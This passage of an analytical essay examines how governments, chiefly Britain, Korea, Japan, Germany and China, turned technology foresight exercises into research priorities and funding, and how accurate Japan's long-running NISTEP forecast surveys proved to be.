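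A priority list excludes very little if it is long or its entries are broad, but a short list of narrow entries would disappoint most of the people whose support the organisers need. Small countries are sometimes more selective. Ireland held a foresight exercise in the late 1990s and eventually concentrated on biotechnology, especially for food, and on information and communications technology. Gassler and colleagues describe the link between the exercise and the choice as loose, and even those two priorities were broad.

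A list also doesn't show how close the decisions were. In a more recent British exercise, the *Drivers of technological needs project*, the organisers charted the spread of experts' scores before and after a workshop where the experts discussed their differences. The results contributed to the government's first attempt to compare its strategic interests in 50 technologies. Charts like these at least show officials whether the experts really prefer the fifth technology to the fifteenth.

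### How nanotechnology was left out

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Britain started early in this field. Lord Sainsbury, then science minister, said in a speech that a National Initiative on Nanotechnology began in 1986. He added that a programme under LINK, the government's scheme for joint research between universities and industry, ran from 1988 to 1996 but "was not continued" (Sainsbury 2003, in *Nanotechnology Opportunities and Threats*).

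The foresight programme did not flag nanotechnology as a priority in 1995. In November 1996 Times Higher Education reported POST's finding that British centres of expertise in the subject had difficulty getting government support because the National Initiative and the LINK programme had stopped offering new money. The following year POST wrote that absence from the priority lists appeared to be "a fatal handicap" for subjects such as nanotechnology competing for support. It warned that if only subjects on the original lists could get funds, the agenda would remain as the panels had seen it in 1994 or earlier.

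The grant figures are less dramatic. According to Hansard (1997), new nanotechnology grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the main public funder of the subject, more than trebled from £12.9 million in 1992–93 to £40.8 million in 1994–95. They fell by about half, to £19.9 million, in the year after the panels reported, then recovered slightly to £22.5 million, still well above the 1992–93 level. The fall may have had other causes, since a few large grants can make one year look exceptional. Researchers could still apply for ordinary grants, which the council awarded on scientific quality, and this funding kept research in the subject going. The handicap was probably most serious in schemes that favoured foresight priorities.

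In 2004 a House of Commons committee concluded that Britain had lost its early lead in nanotechnology. Times Higher Education's *UK no longer at nanotechnology forefront due to lack of foresight* reports that the committee blamed the Department of Trade and Industry and the scientific community. It thought the benefits had been too uncertain and distant for industry to get involved without government encouragement. If so, panels drawn mainly from industry were unlikely to champion the subject. Dividing the panels by sector can't have helped either, because nanotechnology had possible uses in electronics, medicine and materials but no panel of its own.

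Critics chose nanotechnology as an example afterwards, and any list will miss something that later becomes important. A fair test would also count the fields the panels left out that came to nothing. But omitting nanotechnology is harder to excuse than most omissions, because the government had funded a national initiative in it for years before the panels met.

The organisers could have reduced the damage by revising the list as well as the panels. The Office of Science and Technology's *Foresight First Progress Report 1996* describes how they merged two panels, split the agriculture and environment panel and created a new one for marine technology. In late 1995 a Commons committee had advised participants to be willing to "adapt or even abandon" the original results, Times Higher Education reported. That is good advice, though a company or university that has planned around a priority will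 not want it dropped a year later.

### The Royal Society and the organisers

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published its assessment, *Technology Foresight*, in October 1995. It welcomed the programme, praised the new contacts between universities and industry, and hoped that foresight was "here to stay", but it criticised how the panels had reached their conclusions. The boundaries between panels seemed arbitrary, and subjects that crossed them got too little attention. Attendance kept changing because senior members could not come to every meeting. Panels felt pressure to draw conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data, and they did too little work on alternative futures.

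The society also said it had "sufficient anecdotal evidence" that some findings had been fitted to the interests of a single organisation. It named neither the organisation nor the panel, so the charge is impossible to check. Panel members conceded to POST that the process was somewhat subjective and that its results depended on who was on the panel and how much time they had.

Every panel had declined to rank its final priorities, and the society thought this wise. It called it "wholly inappropriate" to treat the steering group's ranking as definitive after a first experiment, and it worried that funders would automatically give low priority to anything the panels had not highlighted. It insisted that scientific excellence should remain the only criterion for supporting basic research. It also argued that the programme was about markets and technologies and could not predict how scientific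 knowledge would develop.

If that is right, the exercise could not achieve Irvine and Martin's original aim of finding promising areas of science. The society was defending its own interests here, since its fellows include many people who depend on grants for basic research. It was also not entirely consistent. It praised the panels for refusing to rank, yet hoped further work would produce "a more authoritative set of priorities" and wanted the government to look for a better way to reach a national consensus on them. It asked for an independent study of costs and benefits before the exercise was repeated.

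The organisers had a reasonable answer to some of this. They were running the programme for the first time, to a deadline ministers had set, and they had consulted far more widely than British governments usually did. Georghiou and Keenan add that although the priorities were broad, people generally accepted them and understood them as subjects for further action, not as an attempt to second-guess scientists' creativity.

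The OST also said repeatedly that foresight was a dialogue between industry, government and scientists, not a way of "picking winners". Times Higher Education's *Science seedcorn must be nurtured* (1995) questioned how a steering group told to prioritise technologies could avoid appearing to pick winners. Defenders were still making a similar case five years later, at a discussion recorded by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000). Some speakers wanted the government to drop the foresight machinery, consult one good expert in each industry and act. Others replied that part-time volunteers with too few staff could not be expected both to predict the future and to decide how to respond, and that their job was to produce "provocations, not plans to be implemented".

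This fairly describes what the volunteers could manage, but not what the government had asked them for. The 1993 White Paper had promised help with priorities for public spending, and officials had pressed the steering group for a list specific enough to act on. A panel that only wants to provoke discussion can safely leave out nanotechnology, as long as funders don't treat the omission as a judgement against the field.

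## How priorities reach research budgets

In May 1995, the British steering group published its 27 priorities and the government launched a fund, Foresight Challenge, to support them. This was an advance on the Royal Society's list of neglected subjects, which had gone to universities in the 1940s with no money attached. According to POST, the fund was £40 million over three years, from the Department of Trade and Industry's budget. Universities, research organisations and companies could apply jointly for money to work on subjects the foresight programme had flagged.

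More than 500 applications arrived in the first round, and the budget covered 24 of them. One winner was a National Creative Technologies Centre for film, video and computing. In another project, financial institutions studied risk with the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, a partnership that Stewart thought nobody would have expected before foresight. In October 1996, he wrote that £30 million of public money had attracted another £62 million from industry. The £30 million figure perhaps leaves out money the government had not yet committed. Many of the losing proposals went on to research councils, ministries or the older LINK scheme for joint research, and some eventually got money there.

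The government had reserved the fund for foresight priorities, but these were so broad that the people judging the applications did most of the choosing. They had to reject about 95 percent of the proposals, and a priority as broad as "materials" did not help them decide which ones.

The need for industrial partners probably mattered more. Industry contributed about £2 for every £1 of public money. A company that spends its own money on a project has some reason to think it worthwhile, which is a useful check on a panel's enthusiasm. But companies seldom pay for research whose benefits are distant or hard to keep to themselves, and Irvine and Martin had recommended foresight for that kind of research.

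The government also redirected money it was already spending. LINK now concentrated entirely on foresight priorities, and by June 1997 POST counted 15 new projects, with £67.5 million of public funding over their lifetimes. This was more than Foresight Challenge had, but much of it might have gone to joint research anyway, under other headings. Stewart reported an upsurge in LINK's funding, so at least part of the money was probably new to the scheme.

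POST found that, even with two funds available, progress on many priorities was rather slow and depended on individual "project champions", who were often part-time volunteers. A champion had to bring universities and companies together and then persuade a ministry to pay. A subject with an energetic champion could therefore get ahead of one the panels had thought more important. POST suggested that the OST give the champions more support.

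The OST had the most authority over the research councils, which reported to it, and it claimed to have greatly influenced their priorities. It had much less power over ministries with their own research budgets. A coordinating committee, the Whitehall Foresight Group, dealt mainly with those ministries' research priorities, although many of the panels' recommendations were about regulation. POST recorded concern that ministries were not responding enough. In 1995 the OST had moved from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to the Department of Trade and Industry, and people wondered whether it could still influence other departments.

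### A few large projects or many small ones

Many people told POST that, after so much work, foresight *should* be picking winners. The steering group had recommended developing some of the more promising ideas into working demonstrators, to show companies that a technology was worth developing further. AIRTO, an association of independent research organisations, wanted three or four task forces a year to push the most important priorities. Critics of the existing schemes thought the money was spread too thinly. They pointed out that the Department of Trade and Industry had cut its technology budget by far more than it was spending on foresight, and that the United States, Japan and Korea put much more into comparable national projects.

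Others wanted foresight to build on the science base without redirecting it. They thought it could identify neglected subjects and find out what stopped companies from using research, while scientists kept choosing most of their own problems.

In a competition for urban transport projects in the late 1990s, the German research ministry concentrated its money much more than the British schemes did. The table compares them.

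| Scheme | Proposals | Projects funded | Public money | Average per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight Challenge, first round | more than 500 | 24 | up to £40m | £1.7m at most |
| LINK, new projects from 1995 to 1997 | not known | 15 | £67.5m | £4.5m |
| German urban transport projects | 155 | 5 | about €78m | about €16m |

The right size for a project depends partly on the subject. A city can't learn much about a new traffic-management system by trying it on two streets, so a small grant would be wasted. A chemist with an idea for a catalyst can learn a good deal from a small grant, and ten such grants give a funder ten chances of success.

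Whether a large bet makes sense also depends on the quality of the list. Someone would have had to narrow the British priorities considerably first, and nobody had yet done so. POST took the gap between 500 applications and 24 awards as a sign that foresight's potential was going unused. That may be right, but any scheme that offers to share costs attracts applicants, and the number of applications doesn't show how many of the rejected projects deserved support.

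Korea tried a compromise in its 21st Century Frontier Programme, which began in 1999. Gassler and colleagues report that each project received about $8 million for ten years, and its manager was free to decide how to spend it. Every three years the science ministry checked whether the manager was meeting the project's goals. A funder who reviews large projects this way can tolerate more mistakes in choosing them, provided it actually stops the ones that fail.

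### Korea's legal duty

Korea's Framework Act on Science and Technology, passed in January 2001, requires the government to hold regular technology foresight exercises and, according to Harper, to put the results into its science and technology policy. The version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) lists has separate articles on master plans, forecasting and allocating the research budget.

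Choi and Choi explain in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* how a technology gets from a foresight exercise into a government plan. Both worked at KISTEP, the government institute that runs the exercises. Experts first list and assess future technologies. Officials then select core technologies from the list and prepare a road map for each. The results go into the five-year Basic Plan that each new administration draws up, which is the top policy document for Korean science.

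In its second plan, for 2008 to 2012, the government named 90 national key technologies, after a foresight exercise had proposed 200. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Technology foresight in Korea*, describe how the organisers derived 20 future issues and 40 needs from global trends in five areas, then proposed technologies to meet them, looking as far ahead as 2050. Harper dates this exercise to 2008, while Choi and Choi say that a 2007 revision of an earlier foresight exercise contributed to the same plan. These may be two descriptions of the same work.

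Keeping 90 technologies out of 200 is not very selective, but the government cut the next list much more. The fourth exercise, in 2010 and 2011, produced 652 future technologies. The committees responsible for the research budget and the ministries that fund research then reviewed the list, and the third Basic Plan had 120 "national strategic technologies".

Officials therefore did most of the selecting, although the exercise supplied the candidates. A ministry has good reason to defend technologies it already supports, so this stage may have favoured existing programmes. But the people who would have to find the money had seen the list and agreed to it, whereas the British steering group had no such agreement.

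Inclusion in the plan did not determine how much funding a technology received. In 2004 Gassler and colleagues described a budget process in which each ministry negotiated separately with the Ministry of Planning and Budget. The National Science and Technology Council was officially the highest authority on research priorities and evaluated the ministries' programmes each year, but the negotiations generally had more effect. Council meetings usually ended with an approval that left the ministries to work out compromises among themselves.

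The science ministry, responsible for national foresight, controlled only 17 percent of government research spending in 2002. The industry ministry had 16 percent, and the information and defence ministries had 13 percent each. Programmes often overlapped. In response, the president decided to make the science minister a vice-prime minister, with more power to coordinate the other ministries.

The Korean government sometimes chose priorities before a foresight exercise was finished. In July 2003, two years after the law and just as the third exercise was beginning, it chose its ten growth industries based on the size of the world market, strategic importance, trends in markets and technology, Korea's chances of competing, and the likely effect on the economy. These criteria are reasonable, and officials could apply most of them without consulting thousands of scientists.

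Legislators seem to have later amended the law to narrow the gap between plan and budget. The articles on budget coordination and on a long-term investment strategy are numbered 12-2 and 7-2, which in Korean statutes usually means that they were added after the law was first passed. According to Digital Today, the investment strategy is now the top statutory plan for the national research budget and sets five-year goals for it. The law can make a government consult experts and publish priorities, but it has not protected total funding. The government cut its research budget for 2024 by about 15 percent while both the law and a Basic Plan were in force.

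### National plans in Japan and China

Japan's Science and Technology Basic Act of 1995 led to a series of five-year plans, the first covering 1996 to 2000. Atsushi Ogasawara, then director of NISTEP's foresight centre, wrote in the Japan Economic Foundation's magazine in 2015 that the main purpose of the national survey was to provide information on research priorities for these plans and for the strategies of individual ministries. In his account, the government moved after 2000 from building agreement between sectors towards setting priorities from the top, with closer links between the surveys and policy.

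How much the plans owed to the surveys is uncertain. Harper repeats NISTEP's report that the surveys influenced the first three plans and Innovation 25, a long-term government strategy, but NISTEP runs the surveys and so is not a neutral source. Urashima (2023), also writing from inside the institute, says in *Future of S&T developments contributing to Carbon neutrality* that the effort to supply basic information for the plans began only with the eighth survey, which came out in 2005, just before the third plan began. The first plan could have drawn only on the fifth survey or earlier ones, because the sixth did not appear until 1997.

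Planners are not obliged to act on the information a survey gives them. They can use it to find new subjects or to justify subjects they had already chosen, and the published plan may look the same in both cases. NISTEP also had competition inside the government. From 2005 the economy ministry published its own yearly road map, more closely tied to industry, until the 2011 earthquake forced it to cover fewer sectors.

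Survey answers about money call for particular caution. In Japan's eleventh survey, experts most often chose more research funding when asked which policies would help make technologies work. Respondents in Korea's fourth exercise also put it first, at 31.6 percent. Many respondents presumably expected to apply for the money. They may have been right that money was the main obstacle, but a government deciding between fields learns little when experts in every field ask for more.

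In China, the science ministry ran a national foresight programme in 2002 and 2003, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences followed with a larger one from 2003 to 2006. The academy's study covered 737 technology topics in eight fields and looked ahead to 2020. In June 2003 the government began separate strategic studies for a medium- and long-term plan for science and technology, and more than 1,000 scientists took part.

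The resulting plan appeared in 2006, ran to 2020 and included 16 very large national projects, such as a passenger jet and the development of new drugs, which gave the government something specific to fund. The academy says that policy-makers used its foresight results as a reference. But its study was still under way when the planners were at work, and many of the same institutions took part in both, so it is hard to say which ideas began in the foresight exercise.

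New Zealand connected its priorities to money more directly. After a foresight programme in 1998 and 1999 with about 140 sector groups, the government organised its research policy around four goals for knowledge, the economy, the environment and society. It gave each goal its own funding schemes, each with a set budget. Gassler and colleagues considered the priorities very influential for that reason. The goals were too broad to exclude much research, so most of the real choices were made within the schemes.

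A growing budget also helps new priorities get funded. When Luxembourg held its national foresight exercise, it expected its research funding to rise sevenfold in eight years, so it could pay for new priorities without taking money away from anyone. It used the results to direct its funding programmes.

### Germany's lead projects

A research ministry can also apply foresight results through its own programmes, without a special fund or a law. According to Harper, Germany's Delphi '98 survey shaped the research priorities of the ministry's lead projects, in which large groups of companies, universities and public bodies worked on a practical problem.

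*Mobilität in Ballungsräumen*, a set of slides from the research ministry (BMBF), describes the urban transport competition. The ministry chose five lead projects from 155 proposals in three stages. The five projects cost about €156 million in total, and the ministry paid half. The Stuttgart project had 44 partners, including DaimlerChrysler and IBM, and worked on traffic information and shared rides for commuters. The Dresden project included a driverless suburban train.

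The slides give city traffic as the reason for the competition and don't mention a survey. Delphi '98 came out at the beginning of 1998, and the first transport projects started that August, after all three stages of the contest, so the ministry had probably chosen the theme before it saw the final results. It could still have heard about the work of the survey's expert committees, which began in 1996. Other lead projects may have owed more to the survey.

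The ministry had planned further activities using Delphi '98, but a general election intervened that September. Cuhls, who worked at the institute that ran the survey, explains in *Development and Perspectives of Foresight in Germany* that the new government needed time to organise itself and gave no priority to a project inherited from its opponents. Companies and others still used the data, Cuhls adds. A foresight exercise takes two years or more, so its sponsor may well lose office before the results arrive, and an exercise whose results belong to one minister is especially vulnerable.

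The ministry took direct charge of its next exercise, Futur. It aimed to produce "lead visions", each describing a future social problem and the research it called for. Niwa describes the selection in *Futur*. About 1,460 people had joined by May 2002. In the first workshops they suggested roughly 2,000 topics, which the organisers grouped into 21 packages and the participants discussed at a conference. Participants, ministry officials and an advisory council then voted or gave opinions, and the minister, Edelgard Bulmahn, chose 12. Further rounds reduced these to five, and the ministry approved four visions.

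One of the four topics, "Understanding thought processes", was not among the 12. It had been dropped at the first selection, but the ministry revived it and sent it forward without the scenario workshops the others had gone through. Some critics said this showed a lack of transparency. Others thought the ministry was being flexible and taking responsibility, as an elected government should. Both views seem fair. The minister had the final say throughout, and participants who had spent months narrowing the list could reasonably have wondered how much their work counted.

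The four visions brought no new money. Instead, the ministry planned to change its priorities for existing research funds, starting the following year. IZT's *FUTUR*, a project page from the Berlin institute that wrote the scenarios, says that the visions went into the ministry's funding programmes. After outside reviewers asked for a dedicated budget, the ministry set up a fund for the visions in 2004, a year before Futur ended.

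In 2007 the ministry began another foresight process, to look further ahead than its existing technology strategy. According to the organisers, it led to a new department for cooperation between humans and machines, and to small seed projects on new ways of producing and consuming. A new department may help a field more than a single grant, because its staff will argue for the subject in every later budget, though they may keep doing so after the subject has stopped being promising.

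### What governments chose in 2025 and 2026

Governments now direct far more money to named fields than Foresight Challenge did, but they rarely choose those fields directly from a national foresight exercise. The table shows recent choices in five countries. The sums cover different things and different periods, so they indicate the rough scale of funding but can't be used to rank the countries.

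| Country | What the government chose | Money | Who made the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Industrial strategy sectors, with large sums for AI and quantum technologies | £8.3bn for government and societal priorities over four years from April 2026 | Ministers |
| Germany | AI, quantum technologies, microelectronics, biotechnology, fusion and climate-neutral energy, climate-neutral mobility | More than €2bn for fusion by 2029 | Coalition parties, then the cabinet |
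| Japan | 17 strategic fields, including AI and semiconductors, shipbuilding and fusion | No separate research total; the 2021–25 plan aimed for ¥30 trillion of government research spending in all fields | A cabinet-level committee |
| Korea | 12 strategic technologies in the 2023–27 plan, with a new plan in preparation | 8.5 trillion won proposed for strategic technologies in 2026 | Ministries and expert committees |
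| China | Quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion, brain–computer interfaces, robotics and AI, 6G | 398 billion yuan for all science and technology in the central government's 2025 budget | The Communist Party leadership |

The British sum is more than £2 billion a year, about a fifth of UK Research and Innovation's budget, compared with about £13 million a year for Foresight Challenge. Prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so the real increase is more than seventyfold. The favoured sectors come from an industrial strategy that ministers published in June 2025. Some of the technologies went through an expert assessment, in which the government compared more than 50 candidates before naming five as critical in 2023, including AI and quantum technologies. This assessment was closer to a critical technologies exercise than to the 1994 consultation.

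Germany's six technologies come from its High-Tech Agenda, which the cabinet adopted in July 2025. The coalition parties had largely settled the list that spring while negotiating their programme for government. This solves the problem Delphi '98 ran into, since a new government will not shelve a list it has just written. It also means the list will last only as long as the coalition stays interested in it.

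Foresight still has its clearest formal role in Japan. The twelfth survey came out in time for the planners working on the seventh Basic Plan, which covers the five years from April 2026. In November 2025, however, a new government headquarters for growth strategy named 17 fields for investment. The list partly overlaps with the survey. Three of the five topics that experts rated most important concerned floods or dangerous weather, and disaster prevention is one of the 17 fields. But the list also includes shipbuilding, port logistics, and entertainment such as films and games, which relate more to industry and trade than to the topics the experts rated highest.

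Korea's list of strategic technologies has become much shorter. The third science and technology plan had 120. While officials were preparing the fifth, Asia Business Daily's *'Key Investment' National Strategic Technologies Reduced Sharply from 100 to 20* reported a drastic cut. The final list has 12, including batteries, nuclear power and hydrogen, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, *5th Basic Science and Technology Master Plan*. Each of these entries could hold dozens of the older ones, so the shorter list may be no more selective. Officials still have to decide which kind of battery to support, for example, and they make that decision later and less publicly.

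The money for strategic technologies was about a quarter of the 35.3 trillion won that the Korean government proposed for research in 2026. The fifth plan was meant to run until 2027, but a new president took office in June 2025 and the new government began a sixth early, for 2026 to 2030. Digital Today reports that a committee of about 90 experts drafted it, including specialists in the social sciences, humanities and economics as well as science and technology. The ministry held a public hearing on the draft on 28 May 2026. Ministries and local governments have to write yearly plans under the final version, and the investment strategy for the research budget is based on it.

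The Chinese list comes from the recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which the party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The committee presented these fields as future sources of growth. In a separate passage it called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in areas such as integrated circuits, machine tools and basic software, where China wants to depend less on foreign suppliers. Choosing the second group required little foresight, because Chinese officials already knew from American export controls which technologies they could not count on buying. The leadership consulted widely on the first group but published little of what it heard, so outsiders can't tell whether brain–computer interfaces were included because of an expert survey or because an official thought they belonged on the list.

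## How accurate the forecasts proved to be

Most of the forecast dates in Japan's early surveys have now passed, and NISTEP has gone back several times to check what happened with the old topics. According to Yokoo, no other country has an unbroken series of such surveys, so Japan's is the longest record of its kind.

By 2010, about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had been fully or partly realised. How impressive this realisation rate is for forecasts that looked up to 30 years ahead depends mostly on what the judges meant by "partly".

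### The judges and their grades

NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast* reported the first check in 1992. It covered 530 of the 644 topics from the first survey, in 1971, and put the realisation rate at 64 percent. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) checked the first survey again and also checked the second.

For the 2010 check, NISTEP used the same 12 panels, with 135 experts, that were writing the topics for its new survey. The five old surveys had 4,320 topics, an average of 360 per panel if the panels reviewed them all. Each panel had one meeting scheduled for this work, in January 2010, and also had to discuss the new survey's interim results there. Members may have done much of the judging beforehand, but they can't have spent long on each topic. They knew their subjects well, but they were also helping to run the next survey, which gave them some reason to want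 the old ones to look good.

The judges graded each topic as realised, partially realised or not realised. The 1997 report allowed the middle grade in three situations:

- The topic had several parts, and some had come about while others had not.
- The wording gave no measurable standard, so the verdict was open to interpretation.
- Events had met part of the requirement.

Under the second rule, a forecast too vague to be clearly wrong counts as a partial success. The first rule is also generous. One topic from 1971 concerned fertilisation outside the body, growing a fetus outside the body, or an artificial womb. In 1997, NISTEP listed it as realised early. Test-tube babies had been born since 1978, but no baby had come from an artificial womb. The same report gives the same rating to a topic about data from probes near Uranus, Neptune and Pluto and beyond the solar system, although no probe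 reached Pluto until 2015.

The judges did not compare the forecast year with the year a topic came about. Yokoo explains that it can be difficult to say exactly when something happened. This is true of many topics. For example, nobody can name the year online shopping became widespread. But the judges could still have checked whether each topic had come about by its forecast date. Because they didn't, a development that experts expected in 1985 but that arrived in 2005 counts as a success when judged in 2010.

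### How much depends on partial cases

The table, based on a breakdown of NISTEP's checks, shows the state of each survey's topics about 20 years later. The last column counts a partly realised topic as half.

| Survey | Full | Partial | Not realised | Full or partial | Half credit for partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% | 46% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 42% | 37% | 63% | 42% |
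| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% | 46% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% | 44% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% | 39% |

One figure here differs from the published breakdown, which labels 63 percent of the second survey's topics as partially realised and 16 percent as not realised. The 1997 report counted 114 topics as realised, 232 as partially realised and 203 as not realised, or 21, 42 and 37 percent. The 63 percent is evidently the sum of the first two. The other rows appear to be labelled correctly, since the first row matches the 64 percent from 1992 and the last three add up to roughly the overall rate.

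Most of the forecasts failed if only full realisation counts as success, and by that measure accuracy fell steadily from one survey to the next. When partly realised forecasts are also counted, the experts were right about two times in three, with no decline. In the fifth survey, including them raises the success rate from 10 percent to 68 percent.

The fall in full realisation probably reflects a change in the topics rather than worse forecasting by the experts. Respondents expected about 24 percent of the first survey's topics to be realised fairly soon, compared with less than 2 percent of the fifth's. The share of topics about widespread use also rose, from 19 to 27 percent. Such topics depend on social conditions as well as technology, and judges often graded them as partly realised because it was hard to decide how much use counted as widespread.

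The realisation rate also depends on which topics the judges left out. In 1997 they dropped those that were not yet due, which is fair, but kept any that had come about early. Counting every topic on the original lists lowers the rate from 64 to 58 percent for the first survey and from 63 to 53 percent for the second. The effect can be much larger in a single field. The second survey's space topics had a rate of 94 percent, or 17 out of 18, but the judges had dropped 14 of the original 32.

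NISTEP later commissioned a check that involved a more thorough search for evidence. The Institute for Future Technology carried it out, but the institute had also worked on the ninth survey, so this was not an outside assessment. The check covered 1,596 topics: all 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that had already been judged failures. The assessors searched press releases and news reports for each topic and consulted NISTEP's network of specialists on doubtful cases. People with experience of foresight made the final judgments. The assessors again found that about 70 percent of the topics had come about fully or partly. This result is somewhat better than the earlier ones because the topics included some with distant forecast dates and some that had already failed once.

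None of these rates is a good measure of how well the thousands of respondents forecast, because they only rated and dated topics that small committees had written. If a committee lists a hundred plausible developments and 70 of them happen, most of the credit belongs to the committee. The respondents can be judged only on the ratings and dates they added.

### Were the dates any good?

The 1997 report grouped topics by forecast date, which allows a rough test of accuracy. The table shows the share of topics in each group that had come about by 1996, and it covers every topic in the two surveys.

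| Forecast date | First survey, full | First survey, full or partial | Second survey, full | Second survey, full or partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 or earlier | 38% | 77% | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |
| 1996–2000 | 9% | 26% | 7% | 30% |
| 2001 or later | 3% | 22% | 2% | 18% |

Developments that respondents expected soon were much more likely to have happened than those they expected later. Topics that many respondents doubted were also less likely to have come about. The first survey had 72 topics that at least 30 percent of respondents said would never come about. By 1996, 81 percent of these had not, compared with 42 percent of all topics. The second survey had only 20 such topics, but 90 percent of them had not come about.

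The forecast dates were too early. Even well-judged dates would leave many topics late, because about half the people who give a date choose one later than the median. But of the topics that the first survey placed between 1991 and 1995, only about a third had been even partly realised by 1996, and fewer than one in ten had been fully realised. Of the topics due by 1985, fewer than half had been fully realised by 1996, at least 11 years after their forecast dates.

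Some developments came earlier than forecast. Yokoo reports that when NISTEP checked each survey after 20 years, between 20 and 30 percent of the topics forecast for later dates had already come about. The list of the fifth survey's most striking early arrivals is less convincing, because all 13 topics on it, each more than five years ahead of schedule, were only partly realized. The judges decided in 2009 that scientists had partly developed artificial intelligence that mimics human thought and partly clarified the link between thought and the activity of neurons. They also gave partial credit for bringing the earth's heat budget into balance, although the planet was still warming.

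### Which fields did better, and why topics failed

Realisation rates varied a great deal between fields. These are the verdicts from the 1997 report, on the topics that the judges assessed.

| Field | First survey, full | First survey, full or partial | Second survey, full | Second survey, full or partial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health and medical care | 19% | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| Information | 34% | 65% | 42% | 64% |
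| Space | 35% | 57% | 44% | 94% |
| Energy | 13% | 25% | 14% | 24% |
| Transport | 10% | 25% | 5% | 40% |

Medicine looks much more successful than information technology if partly realised topics count as successes, and much less successful if they don't. In one group of nine topics on how living things work, the judges found one fully realised and the other eight partly realised, so the success rate is either 11 or 100 percent. Energy and transport do badly on both measures.

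Technical problems were the most common reason forecasts failed. According to Yokoo, they accounted for more than 75 percent of the failures in medicine, including an HIV vaccine that experts had expected by 2003. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. In communications and electronics, a rival technology often met the need first. The fifth survey forecast disposal of highly radioactive waste for 2009, but this failed for social reasons.

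Many of the energy forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with science. The second survey took place soon after the oil crisis and included many substitutes for oil, such as liquid fuel from coal. Oil prices then settled, and the substitutes cost too much to be worth using. A chemist who thought the process would work may have been right about the chemistry but had no special ability to forecast the price of oil. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) reasonably concludes that fields which depend on large-scale planning need more frequent reviews.

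The direction of the errors also varied by field. In the fifth survey, respondents expected 46 life science topics to be realised after 2010, but 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two of the topics expected after 2010 were realised early. A government that used the forecast dates to decide which fields were close to producing results would therefore have underrated the life sciences.

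Importance ratings were a poor guide to which topics would be realised. The institute converted the ratings into an index, and in the first survey 24 percent of topics that scored above 90 had been fully realised by 1996, compared with 16 percent of those below 40. In the second survey the figures were 18 and 14 percent. The gap was wider when partly realised topics were included, at 78 and 32 percent in the first survey and 63 and 33 percent in the second, but even then a higher score made little difference between 50 and 90.

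The weak link may exist because researchers and funders work harder on topics that people consider important. Important topics may also be broader, which makes it easier for a judge to find some part that has come about. But the rating was never meant as a forecast, and a cure for a common disease is important however far away it is.

### Online services, cloning and cancer

The surveys' best-known success was anticipating online services. In 1971 respondents expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1987 they expected people across Japan to be exchanging second-hand goods through a computer system by 1994. In 1992 they expected electronic libraries of text, pictures and films to be in widespread use by 2005. The judges counted all of these forecasts as at least partly realised, although none contained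 the word "internet".

The experts predicted how people would use a network more accurately than they predicted the technology behind it. The fifth survey also forecast that by 2004 ISDN, an international system for sending data over digital telephone lines, would connect almost every country, but another technology replaced it. A shop owner could plan knowing only that customers would order from home, but a ministry choosing between research projects needed to know which kind of network people would use.

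Forecasts can become less accurate as the event approaches, as happened with cloning. Respondents to the first survey forecast that laboratory animals would be cloned from body cells in 2000. Experts in the sixth survey forecast 2015 for livestock, just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The topics aren't identical, and one case may be luck. But the later experts knew about decades of failed attempts, which may have made them too pessimistic.

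The experts made the opposite mistake with cancer. In 1977 they expected a practical way to stop tumours from spreading by 1993. The next three surveys each had two dates, because both the medical and the life science sections included the topic. The 1982 survey gave 1999 and 2003, the 1987 survey 2002 and 2005, and the 1992 survey 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032. Leaving aside the date for general use, the goal was always between 13 and 21 years away. Each survey's dates looked firm, so readers could see them receding only by comparing surveys.

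Experts surveyed in 1971 expected big cities to have an integrated traffic control system that kept traffic flowing smoothly by 1983. By 1992, they had moved the date to 2003. Later surveys changed the topic, first to managing demand for road space and then to separate measures such as linking traffic signals to car engines. Rewriting an old topic is sensible when circumstances change, but it makes the original forecast's failure harder to notice.

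### Did the forecasts fulfil themselves?

Some forecasts may have come true partly because companies and ministries acted on them, perhaps including those about the fax machine. In the second survey, respondents rated the importance of working from home by fax and videophone at only 31 and expected it to become possible to some extent by 1998. It arrived earlier than that.

Space is the most obvious field in which experts may be forecasting their own plans. The government pays for most of the work, and the people best qualified to answer a question about a Japanese satellite may be the ones planning to launch it. Plans can fail, however. In the first survey, only 57 percent of the assessed space topics were even partly realized, and manned flights were among the failures.

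Online services are easier to examine, because NISTEP researchers compared the successful topics with a database of government policies. They found that information and electronics became an explicit part of Japanese science policy only between 1982 and 1985, more than a decade after the first survey. Some relevant work had begun earlier under other names. The government's science council mentioned data transmission and database systems in a 1977 report, and the industry ministry's laboratories were working on advanced computers. Commercial internet service reached Japan in 1992, but the policies that mentioned the internet by name dated from the late 1990s or later, and the main legislation came in 2001.

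The researchers thought the earlier work had helped prepare Japan for the internet, which is plausible. The surveys are much less likely to have caused the internet, since it grew largely out of American research. This correct forecast therefore looks like real foresight, at least about what people would want. It also suggests that the government did not act on it very quickly.

A self-fulfilling forecast still counts as a success in the realisation rate, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

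### Accurate forecasts and good choices

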